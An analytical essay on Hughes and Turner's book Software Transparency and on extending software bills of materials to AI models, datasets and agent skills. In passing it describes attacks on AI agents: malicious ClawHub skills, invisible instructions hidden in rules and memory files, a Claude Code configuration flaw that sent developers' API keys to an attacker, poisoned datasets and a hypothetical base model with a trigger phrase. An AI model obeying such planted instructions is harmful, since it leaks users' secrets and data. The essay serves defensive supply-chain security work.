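# Software Transparency by Chris Hughes and Tony Turner, and its bearing on AI supply chains

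## The book's argument for knowing what software contains

*Software Transparency* (2023), by Chris Hughes and Tony Turner, is a handbook on securing software that organisations buy from suppliers or assemble from other people's code. Hughes served in the US Air Force and worked as a federal civil servant before co-founding Aquia, where he is head of security. Turner founded Opswright, which makes security engineering software for critical infrastructure. Their technical editor, Steve Springett, chairs the working group behind CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components. Allan Friedman, who led work on such lists at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) at the time, wrote the foreword.

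The book is about ordinary software, but developers assemble AI systems in much the same way. A company that offers an AI assistant may take the model from one supplier, code from dozens of others and data from another source, and its customers see little of this. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes current systems as mixtures of software, cloud services, AI models and data pipelines, with dependencies that organisations often cannot see. Hughes has since extended the book's argument to AI in his own writing.

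### Basic terms

The software supply chain is all the outside code, tools, suppliers and services that go into a program before it reaches its user. A component is a separately made piece of the program. Many components need others to work, so a program's dependencies can run several layers deep. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on one another. *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials for Cybersecurity* (2025), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate co-signed by CISA and other agencies, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, about a component or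 how it was made.

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on new data. A model card is a document stating a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM extended to models, datasets and other AI components. The CycloneDX version is called ML-BOM.

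### From borrowed code to an inventory

Companies write only part of the software they sell. Much of the rest is open source, meaning code that anyone may read, use and change. Hughes and Turner cite a 2022 study by the security company Synopsys that found open-source code in 97 percent of codebases, and they add that it made up over half of the code. In their chapter on the difficulties of transparency, they describe even Linux, which many people think of as one product, as thousands of products put together.

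This suits attackers. Firewalls and access controls protect a company against what Hughes and Turner call a "push" attack, in which the intruder attacks the company's network directly. In a "pull" attack, the company's staff request an update from a supplier they trust, and the update contains malicious code. The defences let it through because the request came from inside the company. Compromising one supplier can also give attackers access to thousands of customers at once. Some attackers had started targeting suppliers because organisations further down the supply chain had improved their own security, according to a 2017 paper from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that Hughes and Turner cite.

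The best-known figure for the growth of such attacks is ambiguous. Hughes and Turner cite a "742 percent annual increase" over three years from a 2022 report by Sonatype, a vendor of supply chain security tools. Hughes's online preview of the book, Resilient Cyber's *Software Transparency*, omits the word "annual" and gives 742 percent as the increase over the whole period. An annual increase of that size would multiply the number of attacks by about 600 in three years, while a total increase of 742 percent would multiply it by about eight. The book's introduction also reports increases of over 400 percent for 2020 and as much as 650 percent for 2021. If those figures belong to the same series, attacks grew more than thirtyfold in those two years, so the annual wording is probably right.

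Neither text defines an attack. The Atlantic Council, a think tank whose research the book also cites, documented only a little over 100 software supply chain attacks in a decade. Sonatype must have counted something far more common, most likely malicious packages that people upload to public code collections, so its figure is better evidence of how often people attempt attacks than of how much damage they cause.

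Buyers rarely know which components their software contains. In the foreword, Friedman writes that people know more about what is in a Twinkie, an American packaged cake, than about what is in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Part of the reason, according to Friedman, is that suppliers feared a list of components would reveal breaches of open-source licences, and many did not want to admit how much outdated code they shipped or pay for the systems to track it.

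Hughes and Turner's remedy is an inventory of a program's components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM). The idea is older than the attacks that made it popular. Their chapter *Rise of Software Bill of Materials* goes back to a 2014 US bill that would have required component lists in federal software contracts. The bill followed flaws in two common open-source components, Apache Struts 2 and OpenSSL. From 2018 to 2020, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, convened companies and experts to agree on what an SBOM is. An executive order of May 2021 then called on suppliers to give the US government an SBOM with the software they sold it.

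### Log4j, SolarWinds and Kaseya

The book's first chapter has three "landmark cases", and a component list would have been of very unequal use in them.

Log4j is a strong case for knowing what software contains. This free component logs what a Java program does, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers. An attacker who could get chosen text into the log could use the feature to make the machine load and run the attacker's code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a repaired version the next day.

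Finding every copy took far longer. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's official inquiry, reports that nobody had a list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it, and that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Friedman also describes the flaw as fairly easy to fix but hard to find.

A searchable set of SBOMs should have answered that question. NTIA's *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021), last revised five weeks before the flaw became public, promised that a company with SBOMs could learn whether and where an attack affected it "in minutes or hours, instead of days or weeks". For its inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The Board pointed to SBOMs that described their fields differently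 and left out version numbers, which kept buyers from automating the search. Log4j is therefore much stronger evidence for complete, standardised SBOMs than for the ones companies had in 2021.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a network management program that many US agencies used. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The intruders then spied on a smaller group of valuable customers.

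David A. Wheeler's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (Linux Foundation, 2021) explains why the usual precautions failed. The attackers put malware on the build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished program. When a build of Orion started, the malware silently replaced some source files with others that loaded a second piece of malware. SolarWinds signed the result, so customers who checked the signature found it valid, and those who updated promptly were among the first to install the malicious code.

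A component list would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The attackers altered SolarWinds' own code, so a list of Orion's outside components could have been identical before and after. Wheeler still advised users to ask for SBOMs, because most malicious code gets into applications by typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name very close to a legitimate one. In those cases, users who check the SBOM can see the wrong name.

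Managed service providers, which run other firms' computers, use Kaseya's software to administer those machines. In July 2021 criminals exploited flaws in the software to send ransomware through the providers to their customers. An SBOM would probably not have helped much. The flaws were in Kaseya's own product, and public databases did not yet list them, so a search would have returned no match. A small firm in that position needed to know which outside companies could control its machines and with what software.

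### How an SBOM works in practice

Each entry in an SBOM begins with an identifier, since one component can go by several names. For the vulnerable part of Log4j, this might be "log4j-core" from Maven, the main public collection of Java packages. The version number comes next, because a flaw usually affects only some releases. Dependency links then record which component brought in which, so the owner can see whether to update Log4j directly or wait for an update from the maker of another component that contains it.

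Software compares these identifiers and versions with a vulnerability database, such as the US National Vulnerability Database, in which every publicly known flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The Log4j flaw is CVE-2021-44228 and has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. A match shows only that the component is present. The program may never run the faulty part, or the supplier may have removed it. Suppliers can use a separate document, the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), to state whether a known flaw in a component can be exploited in their product. They give the product's status as "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The owner then deals with the remaining flaws by installing an update, deleting the faulty file, blocking suspicious traffic or taking the machine off the network until an update exists.

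Suppose, for illustration, a company runs 400 applications and has SBOMs for 320 of them. A week after the Log4j flaw became public, its security team searches them for versions of log4j-core older than 2.15.0, the first version with a fix.

| Search result | Applications | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM without Log4j | 210 | None for now |
| Log4j 2.15.0 or later | 30 | None for this flaw |
| Older Log4j, VEX answer "not affected" | 20 | Keep the supplier's statement |
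| Older Log4j, no such VEX answer | 52 | Update or work around |
| Log4j with no version number | 8 | Find the version by hand |
| No SBOM at all | 80 | Scan the machines, ask the suppliers |

The team has to deal with 140 applications instead of 400, and it can start at once on the 52 it knows are at risk. It can also repeat the search with little effort. That mattered in December 2021, when researchers kept finding more flaws and the safe version changed from 2.15.0 to 2.17.1 by the end of the month.

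If the tools that produced the SBOMs missed one in ten uses of Log4j, about 12 of the 210 applications in the top row contain it after all, and nobody is checking them.

### Signatures and build records

An attacker can also falsify the SBOM. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of a project that uses version 1.9 of a library called Poco, which has a known flaw. If someone tampers with the process that generates the SBOM so that it records version 1.13 instead, the buyer's software finds no match for a known flaw, and the flaw stays hidden.

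According to its table of contents, the book's chapter on SBOMs has a section on using them with other attestations, including source authenticity, build attestations and Sigstore. Sigstore is a free, open-source set of signing tools. A developer proves their identity through an existing account, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the file. A public log records the signature so that anyone can later check who signed what. Signing an SBOM makes later changes detectable, but it does not show that the list was correct when it was signed, just as SolarWinds' signature on its compromised update did not show that the update was safe.

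A build attestation covers the step at which SolarWinds failed. It records which source code went into a build, which system ran the build and what it produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from Google that opens the book's chapter on commercial guidance, sets graded requirements for these records and for protecting the system that makes them. The system needs protection because an intruder in full control of a build server could also forge its records. Wheeler knew of only one strong long-term countermeasure, which he calls verified reproducible builds, in which independent organisations rebuild the program from the same source code and check that they get exactly the same result. He noted that almost no software allowed this in 2021 and that the change might take years.

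### Objections to SBOMs

The same chapter discusses three objections, under the headings "Visibility for the Attacker", "Intellectual Property" and "Tooling and Operationalization". All three were already part of the public debate around NTIA's work.

Alexander Hoole and Michael Angelo of the software company Micro Focus told NTIA in *Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements* that they were concerned component lists would spread beyond their legitimate users and make it easier to scout a target. NTIA conceded that attackers can use the information but held that they do not need it. Mass attacks such as the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak hit machines indiscriminately, and attackers have tools to identify components, while the same work is slow for defenders and sometimes unlawful.

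Hughes made this argument himself after a congressional hearing in November 2023. In ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*, he grants that the objection has some truth but says attackers "seem to be doing just fine" already. That is convincing for mass attacks, but less convincing for a patient attacker targeting one closed product, because a list would save that person some work. NTIA's other answer, that a supplier can give the list to its customers without publishing it, addresses this case better.

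Trade associations also wrote a letter raising fears about intellectual property, which DFRLab's *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate* (2023) finds exaggerated but not baseless. NTIA replies that a list of ingredients is not a recipe. An SBOM names components but contains no code or algorithms, and where a contract forbids naming a component, the list can mark it as a "known unknown". Axios' *Biden administration's push for a software ingredient list, explained* (2023) reports that company lawyers had a different concern, which the recipe comparison does not address. They worried that a supplier that hands over its list might become liable for later attacks on its products.

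The complaint about tools has held up best. *The SBOM Evolution*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, points out that large companies need different tools for different programming ecosystems and that some tools miss dependencies. NTIA replied to this complaint in 2021 that tools were multiplying and that the CVE system had also started small. The Log4j inquiry then found SBOMs too inconsistent to search automatically. In September 2025, four years after NTIA's reply, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body, was still explaining to recipients what to do with an SBOM. Its *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data* gives thirteen practical uses. In OpenSSF's announcement, Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore blames a failure to explain SBOMs, not the SBOMs themselves.

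Friedman claims less for SBOMs than their critics sometimes assume. He writes that the SBOM is not a "silver bullet" and calls it "a data layer", meaning that others must still build the tools and routines that turn the data into decisions. He notes that CVE numbers don't fix vulnerabilities either, yet the whole field relies on them. In the chapter for software buyers, Hughes and Turner likewise call the SBOM "merely one emerging tool and resource", and they acknowledge that many small firms have little or no security staff. Such firms would need a service provider to use the list.

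### Online services, the nearest precedent for AI

No heading in the book's printed contents mentions AI, not even in the twelfth and last chapter, which is about predictions. The closest topic is in chapter six, on cloud computing, which has a section on the SaaSBOM, an inventory of the online services that a program relies on (SaaS stands for software as a service). Hughes and Turner open that chapter by saying that transparency is a significantly different challenge with cloud services. A buyer who installs a program can examine its files, but a buyer of an online service only sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program calls another. The provider can change what runs behind the API without the buyer seeing any difference.

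Many companies use AI models this way, sending text to a provider's model without ever holding its weights. A SaaSBOM entry can record the provider, where the requests go and what kinds of data they carry. It can record which version of the model handled a request, or what data the model was trained on, only if the provider discloses this.

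## How Hughes applied the argument to AI models, datasets and agents

Hughes applied the inventory argument to AI within a year of the book, in an early 2024 Resilient Cyber article titled *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*. The article discusses OWASP's checklist for organisations that use large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hughes writes that the adage "you can't protect what you don't know you have" applies to these models too. He passes on OWASP's advice to list all AI tools and services, whether built or bought, and to make someone accountable for each. Organisations should also include AI components in their SBOMs and catalogue their data sources, noting how sensitive each one is. He points to CycloneDX's ML-BOM for the format.

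The advice combines two inventories, a list of AI tools that shows where a company uses AI and an SBOM with AI entries that shows what those tools consist of. The adage is most convincing for the list of tools, because staff often use chatbots without telling anyone. Hughes warns that they will keep doing so in secret if they fear punishment. In the Resilient Cyber issue of 26 February 2026, he cites a white paper's average of 1,200 unofficial AI apps per large organisation. SBOMs will not reveal an employee who pastes company data into a website, because the company hasn't bought or installed anything.

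CycloneDX added support for ML-BOMs in 2023, with version 1.5 of the standard. Hughes's article gives the year as 2024, but a revised version, Hughes (2024) in *CISO Perspective*, corrects it. The CycloneDX group, chaired by the book's technical editor, had therefore extended the SBOM to models before Hughes wrote about the idea. In the article, Hughes mostly summarises OWASP's advice and does not discuss how a model differs from a software component.

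That question came up in October 2024, when Hughes interviewed Helen Oakley on his podcast. Oakley directs software supply chain security at SAP and co-led a CISA working group on AIBOMs. According to the episode summary, Resilient Cyber's *S6E32*, she said that AI models, unlike traditional software, keep changing while they run, so organisations have to monitor them and assess the risks in real time. She also warned of vulnerabilities and poisoned datasets on open platforms such as Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. A poisoned dataset is one that someone has tampered with so that models trained on it learn something harmful.

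Oakley's claim about change is too broad. Most language models have fixed weights between releases, and a company that downloads a model can run the same file for years. Changes usually happen around the weights, as when a provider puts a new model behind its API, a developer edits the standing instructions, or the system stores notes from earlier conversations. This matters for the inventory argument because a bill of materials can record a new version or set of instructions, but it could not keep up with weights that changed constantly.

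Oakley described the AIBOM as a subset of the SBOM that covers datasets, training and energy consumption. A buyer can't learn about security flaws from energy use, so she evidently wanted the document to serve regulators as well as security teams. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* describes a similar extension of the SBOM to hardware, prompted by concerns about where semiconductors come from.

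### Agents and their skills

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Agents became Hughes's main subject in 2025. That October, Springer published *Securing AI Agents*, by Ken Huang and Hughes. Its opening chapters introduce agents, the threats to them and how their identities are managed. When Hughes announced the book in his Resilient Cyber newsletter, he listed red teaming (staged attacks that test a system), threat modelling, regulation and the startup market among its topics, but not supply chains. He connected agents to supply chains mainly in his 2026 newsletters.

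The main example was skills, which are packages of instructions, often with some code, that teach an agent a new task. Users download them from online marketplaces much as programmers download packages. In the Resilient Cyber issue of 5 February 2026, Hughes wrote that he had been calling for better supply chain security for agents, and he welcomed a free tool from Cisco that scans skills for malicious content. In the 12 February issue, he called the market for agent extensions "a supply chain nightmare". He was writing about ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that had spread quickly that winter.

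Others confirmed the danger. Underhill (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* that researchers at the security company Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. ClawHub then began to screen skills automatically. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. The two counts come from different searches, so the difference between them does not measure how much the screening helped.

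Hughes overstates one figure. He cites research that found at least one vulnerability in 26 percent of 31,000 skills, and he later writes that this rate is "actively exploited". A vulnerability is only a weakness that someone could exploit, and most of the skills with one were probably written carelessly. Attackers have published malicious skills of their own on ClawHub, but that does not show that they exploit vulnerabilities in other people's skills.

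Hughes soon extended the argument from skills to other files that agents trust. In the issue of 26 February, he lists rules files (standing instructions for a coding agent), memory files (an agent's notes from earlier sessions) and the settings that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Attackers can hide instructions in these files using characters invisible to human readers. He concludes that security teams should govern the files as part of the supply chain, alongside ordinary packages.

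In the Resilient Cyber issue of 6 March 2026, Hughes describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that an attacker could put a setting in a project's configuration file that redirected Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server. When a developer opened the project, Claude Code sent the attacker the developer's API key, the secret code that gives access to their account, before asking whether they trusted the project. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. An ordinary SBOM would probably have left the file out, since a configuration file does not usually count as a component.

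An inventory is less useful for an agent's memory. Hughes points out that a legitimate change to memory and a malicious one are technically the same operation, so a record that the file changed does not show whether the change was malicious. He also reports a proposal for a "Context Bill of Materials", which would track everything that goes into an agent's context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages the model works from. He calls this challenging because the material comes from many sources, often not the user. Since the context changes with every step the agent takes, such a document would be more like an activity log than an inventory.

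In the February issue Hughes also cites a survey by the security company Akto, in which only 21 percent of organisations had full visibility into what their agents did, which tools they called or what data they accessed. His comment, "You cannot secure what you cannot see", is close to the adage from 2024, but it now refers to what a system does rather than what it contains, and a bill of materials covers only the contents.

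Hughes connects some of this work to *Software Transparency* by name. In the February issue he recalls that he and Turner called for visibility across the whole supply chain, not just in the code, and he applies this to the growing amount of code that AI writes. In the March issue he describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered bot that attacked the automated build systems of public software projects in late February. It stole an access token from Trivy, a popular security scanner, then deleted old releases and uploaded a suspicious file to the channel for Trivy's editor extension. Hughes then writes that a tool for build attestations "aligns with" the principles in his and Turner's book.

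A user who checked build attestations could reject a file that the project's own build system had not produced. Attestations would help less if the intruder used the stolen token to change the source code and let the official system build it, because the attestation would then be genuine.

Hughes also reports on work that uses Sigstore and SLSA to sign the descriptions agents publish about themselves and to link each description to the agent's source code. A valid signature would not show that the agent is safe, just as it did not show that SolarWinds' update was safe.

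Hughes is enthusiastic about Cisco's scanner, which relies partly on a language model to judge whether a skill is malicious. But in the same issue he endorses an argument by the security company Lakera that using language models this way is unreliable, because an attacker can manipulate them with the same kind of hidden instructions they are supposed to catch. Cisco's tool also matches known patterns and traces how data moves through a skill, so it fits his call for several layers of defence, but it may still misjudge a cleverly worded skill.

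### Hughes's employers

Hughes has worked for companies that sell products for the problems he describes. In September 2023, three months after the book came out, he became Chief Security Advisor at Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing open-source code. *Chris Hughes Joins Endor Labs as Chief Security Advisor* (Hughes, 2023) lists product strategy and "evangelism" among his duties. In it, he argues that knowing a component is vulnerable is not enough, and he praises Endor's software for working out whether a program can reach the faulty code. The argument is sound, and VEX exists for the same reason, but Hughes is also using it to promote Endor's product.

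Endor Labs later moved into AI with a product that rates the models on Hugging Face, according to SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*. Hughes was still an adviser there in October 2025. He wrote in the Resilient Cyber issue of 21 January 2026 that he had joined Zenity full time at the start of the year as vice president of security strategy, and Zenity's profile of him, *Chris Hughes*, lists that as his current job. Zenity, which secures AI agents inside companies, raised $125 million in August 2026, according to Fortune's *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* (2026).

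Within weeks of joining Zenity, Hughes gave a talk arguing that the most critical AI risks for companies involve agents. His interest in agents predates the job, as he had already co-written a book on them. Still, his ranking of the risks matches what Zenity sells, and many of the figures in his newsletter come from other security vendors. His accounts of how particular attacks work are easier to rely on, because outside researchers found and documented those attacks.

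### Comparing the two supply chains

Hughes has not set out a full comparison between software and AI supply chains. Some of the parallels below are his, and others come from a colleague at Endor Labs or follow from the book.

| Software | AI | Who draws the parallel | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Base model | An inference from the advice Hughes reports, to list AI components in SBOMs | Nobody can swap the base model out of a fine-tuned one |
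| Package registry | Model hub | Hughes, reporting Sonatype's view | Scanners find hidden code more easily than harmful training |
| Dependency tree | Model lineage | George Apostolopoulos of Endor Labs | The model file may not show what it came from |
| Online service | Model API | An inference from the book's cloud chapter | Answers vary, so a change of model is hard to notice |
| Package | Agent skill | Hughes | The harm can lie in plain language |

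Comparing a base model to a software library is useful for finding affected systems but much less useful for repairing them. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a base model to sort claims, and researchers later discover that the base model approves any claim containing a certain phrase. The insurer could learn from an AIBOM that it uses this base model, just as it could have found Log4j in an SBOM. It could fix Log4j by installing the new version, but with the model it must first test whether the fault survived fine-tuning, which may have weakened or removed it. If the fault is still there, the insurer may have to wait for a corrected base model and then repeat the fine-tuning.

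Apostolopoulos, a founding engineer at Endor Labs, says that a program imports many components, while developers usually make a new model by refining a single existing one. He calls the result a model lineage and warns that a model can inherit risks from the one it came from. A lineage is simpler than a dependency tree but can be harder to check. A scanner can often recognise a library inside a program, whereas fine-tuning alters the weights and leaves no reliable label naming the original model. Buyers therefore depend heavily on what the developer declares.

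Training data fits the comparison even less well. Buyers can usually scan a program's libraries because they come with the program, but they can't scan a model's training data because it doesn't come with the model. A company can follow OWASP's advice to catalogue data sources for data it holds itself, but for an outside model it needs the developer's cooperation.

Hughes compares model hubs to package registries in his summary of Sonatype's 2026 report, which calls for hubs to offer the same security guarantees. The report warns of models on Hugging Face that run hidden code when a user loads them, and of downloads that never appear in an SBOM. Checking every model by hand is impossible, because Hugging Face had over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. Hidden code is a familiar problem that scanners can look for, but a model that someone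 has trained to give harmful answers may contain no malicious code for them to find.

This also limits the main use of an SBOM, which is matching components against lists of known flaws. Apostolopoulos told SecurityWeek that the chief danger with open models is that some are built to do harm, rather than that they contain accidental, fixable vulnerabilities. Endor's product therefore scores a model on its security, activity, popularity and quality, and he advises users to watch for models with a poor reputation. These checks should catch crude fakes but would do little against an attacker who compromised a respected developer, as happened at SolarWinds.

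Skills come closest to ordinary packages, since users download them from a shared marketplace and an inventory can record their names, versions and publishers. But a skill's instruction, such as "send the report to this address", may be legitimate in one company and theft in another. Its effect also depends on the agent's permissions, so a useful inventory would have to list those next to the agent's skills.

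As with any online service, the provider of a model behind an API can change it without the customer knowing. Testing helps only partly, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one request to the next. In his 2024 article, Hughes reports OWASP's advice to ask suppliers for independent audits, security tests and even code reviews, at the start and regularly afterwards. A government or a large bank might get these, but a small firm will usually have to accept whatever the provider publishes.

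## What an AI bill of materials records and how it is used

A provider that publishes details about its model can put them in an ML-BOM, which its customers' software can search. CycloneDX introduced this format in version 1.5 of its standard, on 26 June 2023. The latest version CycloneDX lists is 1.7, from October 2025.

### The parts of an ML-BOM

An ML-BOM treats a model as a component, much as an SBOM treats a library. The entry has the type "machine-learning-model" and gives the model's name, version and publisher. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, recommends adding a package URL, a standard identifier that combines the model's hosting site, name and exact version. Many models on Hugging Face have no version number, so the guide instead uses the code that the site gives to each saved state of a model's files.

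A model is usually a folder of weights, settings and often some program code. The publisher can list each file separately in the bill of materials, which helps buyers check the code before running it. Compressed copies can have their own entries, since a company may use only one of them.

Datasets are components of type "data". A publisher can describe a dataset briefly inside the model's entry, which suits private data with no public identifier. For security work, the guide recommends a separate entry because it can record the dataset's own origin and history.

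The model card, a section of the model's entry, gives the training method, the task, the model's internal design and references to the datasets, followed by test results, intended uses and known limits. Another section, the pedigree, names the model's ancestors, which are the models the developer fine-tuned, compressed or converted to another file format to make it. As in an SBOM, dependency links let software trace a product to a model and then to the libraries the model needs. A further section can describe the training run, including the graphics processors used.

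CycloneDX also lets the author mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. Without such a mark, a reader can't tell whether a model needs no other components or the author left them out.

Software can check that an ML-BOM has the right format, but this does not catch entries that are false or make no sense. For example, the official guide gives the model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score, but the guide's explanation suggests that someone mistakenly centred it on the 95 percent confidence level.

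### Tracing a fault in a base model

CycloneDX publishes an example record for a fictional text-to-speech model, version 2.0. Its developer built it on a base model, version 0.9.0, that predicts phonemes, the units of sound in speech. In shortened form, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "text-to-speech-model",
      "version": "2.0",
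      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "base-phoneme-model",
            "version": "0.9.0"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "component-t2s-training-data" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "component-t2s-training-data",
      "type": "data",
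      "name": "Speech Training Data",
      "version": "SNAPSHOT"
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose researchers discover that the base model drops the word "not" from certain sentences. To find out which of its products have the fault, a company that sells talking medicine dispensers and phone menus has to answer four questions in turn.

| Question | What answers it | In the official example |
|---|---|---|
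| Which models come from the faulty one? | The ancestor's name, version and identifier | Name and version only |
| Does the base model have ancestors of its own? | A link to the base model's own record | Present |
| Which products contain the text-to-speech model? | A product record with a dependency link | Missing |
| Where do those products run? | The company's own list of installations | Outside the ML-BOM |

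The search leads from the base model to the text-to-speech model but can't answer the third question, because the example includes neither a product nor any dependency links. The company also needs an SBOM for each product that lists the text-to-speech model as a component. With those SBOMs, it can find and test the affected products.

A gap at the first question is more dangerous, because nobody may notice it. If the developer had left out the pedigree, the search would find nothing, and the company might conclude that its products were safe. The search can also fail when the pedigree is recorded. The example identifies the base model only by name and version, without a package URL or a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes). The search would miss a supplier that entered the same model as "Phoneme Base".

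An example in the official guide, which uses real models, has a similar gap. It lists Meta's Llama 3.2 as the ancestor of a model from the company Unsloth, with a package URL but no version. If a fault affected only one release of Llama 3.2, the record would not show whether Unsloth had used that release.

The dataset entry would be of little use after a poisoning attack because its version, "SNAPSHOT", does not identify a particular copy. If an attacker tampered with the public dataset for one week, nobody could tell from the record whether the developer had downloaded it during that week.

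SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI and for datasets. It describes models and datasets as special kinds of software package and links them with labelled relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on", whereas CycloneDX puts the dataset references in the model card. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that both formats can record where models and datasets came from and what they derive from. For the search above, whether suppliers fill in the fields matters more than which format they use.

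### The G7's minimum elements

Both formats leave most of these fields optional. On 12 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA, published a list of what an "SBOM for AI" should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the list's 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the record, when and with what tool; a signature; how components relate |
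| System level properties | 9 | The whole system's components, producer, version, data flows and area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identifier, producer, hash, training methods, limits and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identifier, content, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities |
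| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime |

These elements supplement the ones for ordinary software, whose current version is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 text has no separate element for a model's ancestors, although the search for a faulty base model depends on them. It puts them under "Model description", together with the model's capabilities and limits. But the metadata cluster also has an element for relationships between components, including cases where one largely derives from another. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the guidance, with one recording a model's ancestors in the relationship element and the other in a prose description that software can't search reliably.

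The working group considered an element recording how far a system can act on its own. It acknowledged that this information would help in judging the damage a compromised system could do, but left the element out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. SPDX 3.0 already has a field for autonomy. The omission is serious for agents because the effect of a malicious skill depends heavily on the agent's permissions.

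The G7 text states that the elements are "not mandatory" and create no standards or legislation. Allan Friedman, who wrote the foreword to *Software Transparency*, and Nick Leiserson argue in their June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology that a voluntary list can't serve as a baseline. They contrast the G7 list with NTIA's 2021 list for ordinary software, whose elements NTIA called necessary. NTIA's list had no legal force of its own either, so this objection is not very strong.

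Their other, more serious complaint is that some elements are so open-ended that suppliers could hardly fill them in consistently. For example, the G7 suggests anything from encryption to physical locks under "security controls". A buyer could read such an answer, but software could not compare it with another supplier's.

Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a shorter list. For a model, it contains the name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, original developer and ancestors, plus links to documents such as the model card. The list for datasets is similar. They think the data's original sources, country of origin and processing history may prove important but are still too hard to record in a standard way.

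They also expect gaps where the information matters most, because many of the largest AI companies treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets. They want suppliers to record such gaps as "known unknowns". When searching for the faulty base model, the company would then see "ancestors unknown" instead of no match, and it could question the supplier.

The memo suggests that, for now, governments and customers could require suppliers to keep component records internally and answer questions about them. A European company with strict privacy obligations might ask a supplier to certify that its training data met certain rules, without seeing the data. Suppliers would find this easier to accept than publishing an AIBOM. But customers would have to trust the suppliers' answers and contact each supplier again whenever someone found a new fault.

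Voluntary guidance can still become a requirement through contracts. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the elements to appear in procurement rules, security questionnaires and insurance forms. The elements also overlap with the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so a supplier could use much of the same material for both.

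US policy on ordinary software is mixed. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit an SBOM when they seek approval. But in January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the rule that suppliers must attest to the security of software they sell to the government, and let agencies judge the risk themselves. A general US requirement for AIBOMs therefore looks unlikely soon, and the pressure on suppliers to provide them will probably come mostly from customers and Europe.

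### Extracting a record from a model card

The easiest way to make an AIBOM is to extract it from what the publisher has already written. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator* is a free online tool that does this for models on Hugging Face. A user enters a model's name, and the tool collects the published information, much of it unstructured text, and arranges it in a CycloneDX file. It also gives the file a completeness score, which rates how well the publisher has documented the model. The project's page has shown a count of 3,085 AIBOMs generated with the tool.

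This saves work and makes gaps easy to see, but it adds no evidence that the information is true. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model whose licence forbids commercial use, but names a free model as the base on the model card. The tool would copy the false name into the AIBOM. That AIBOM could even score higher than one from an honest developer who left the field blank, because the score measures documentation, not accuracy.

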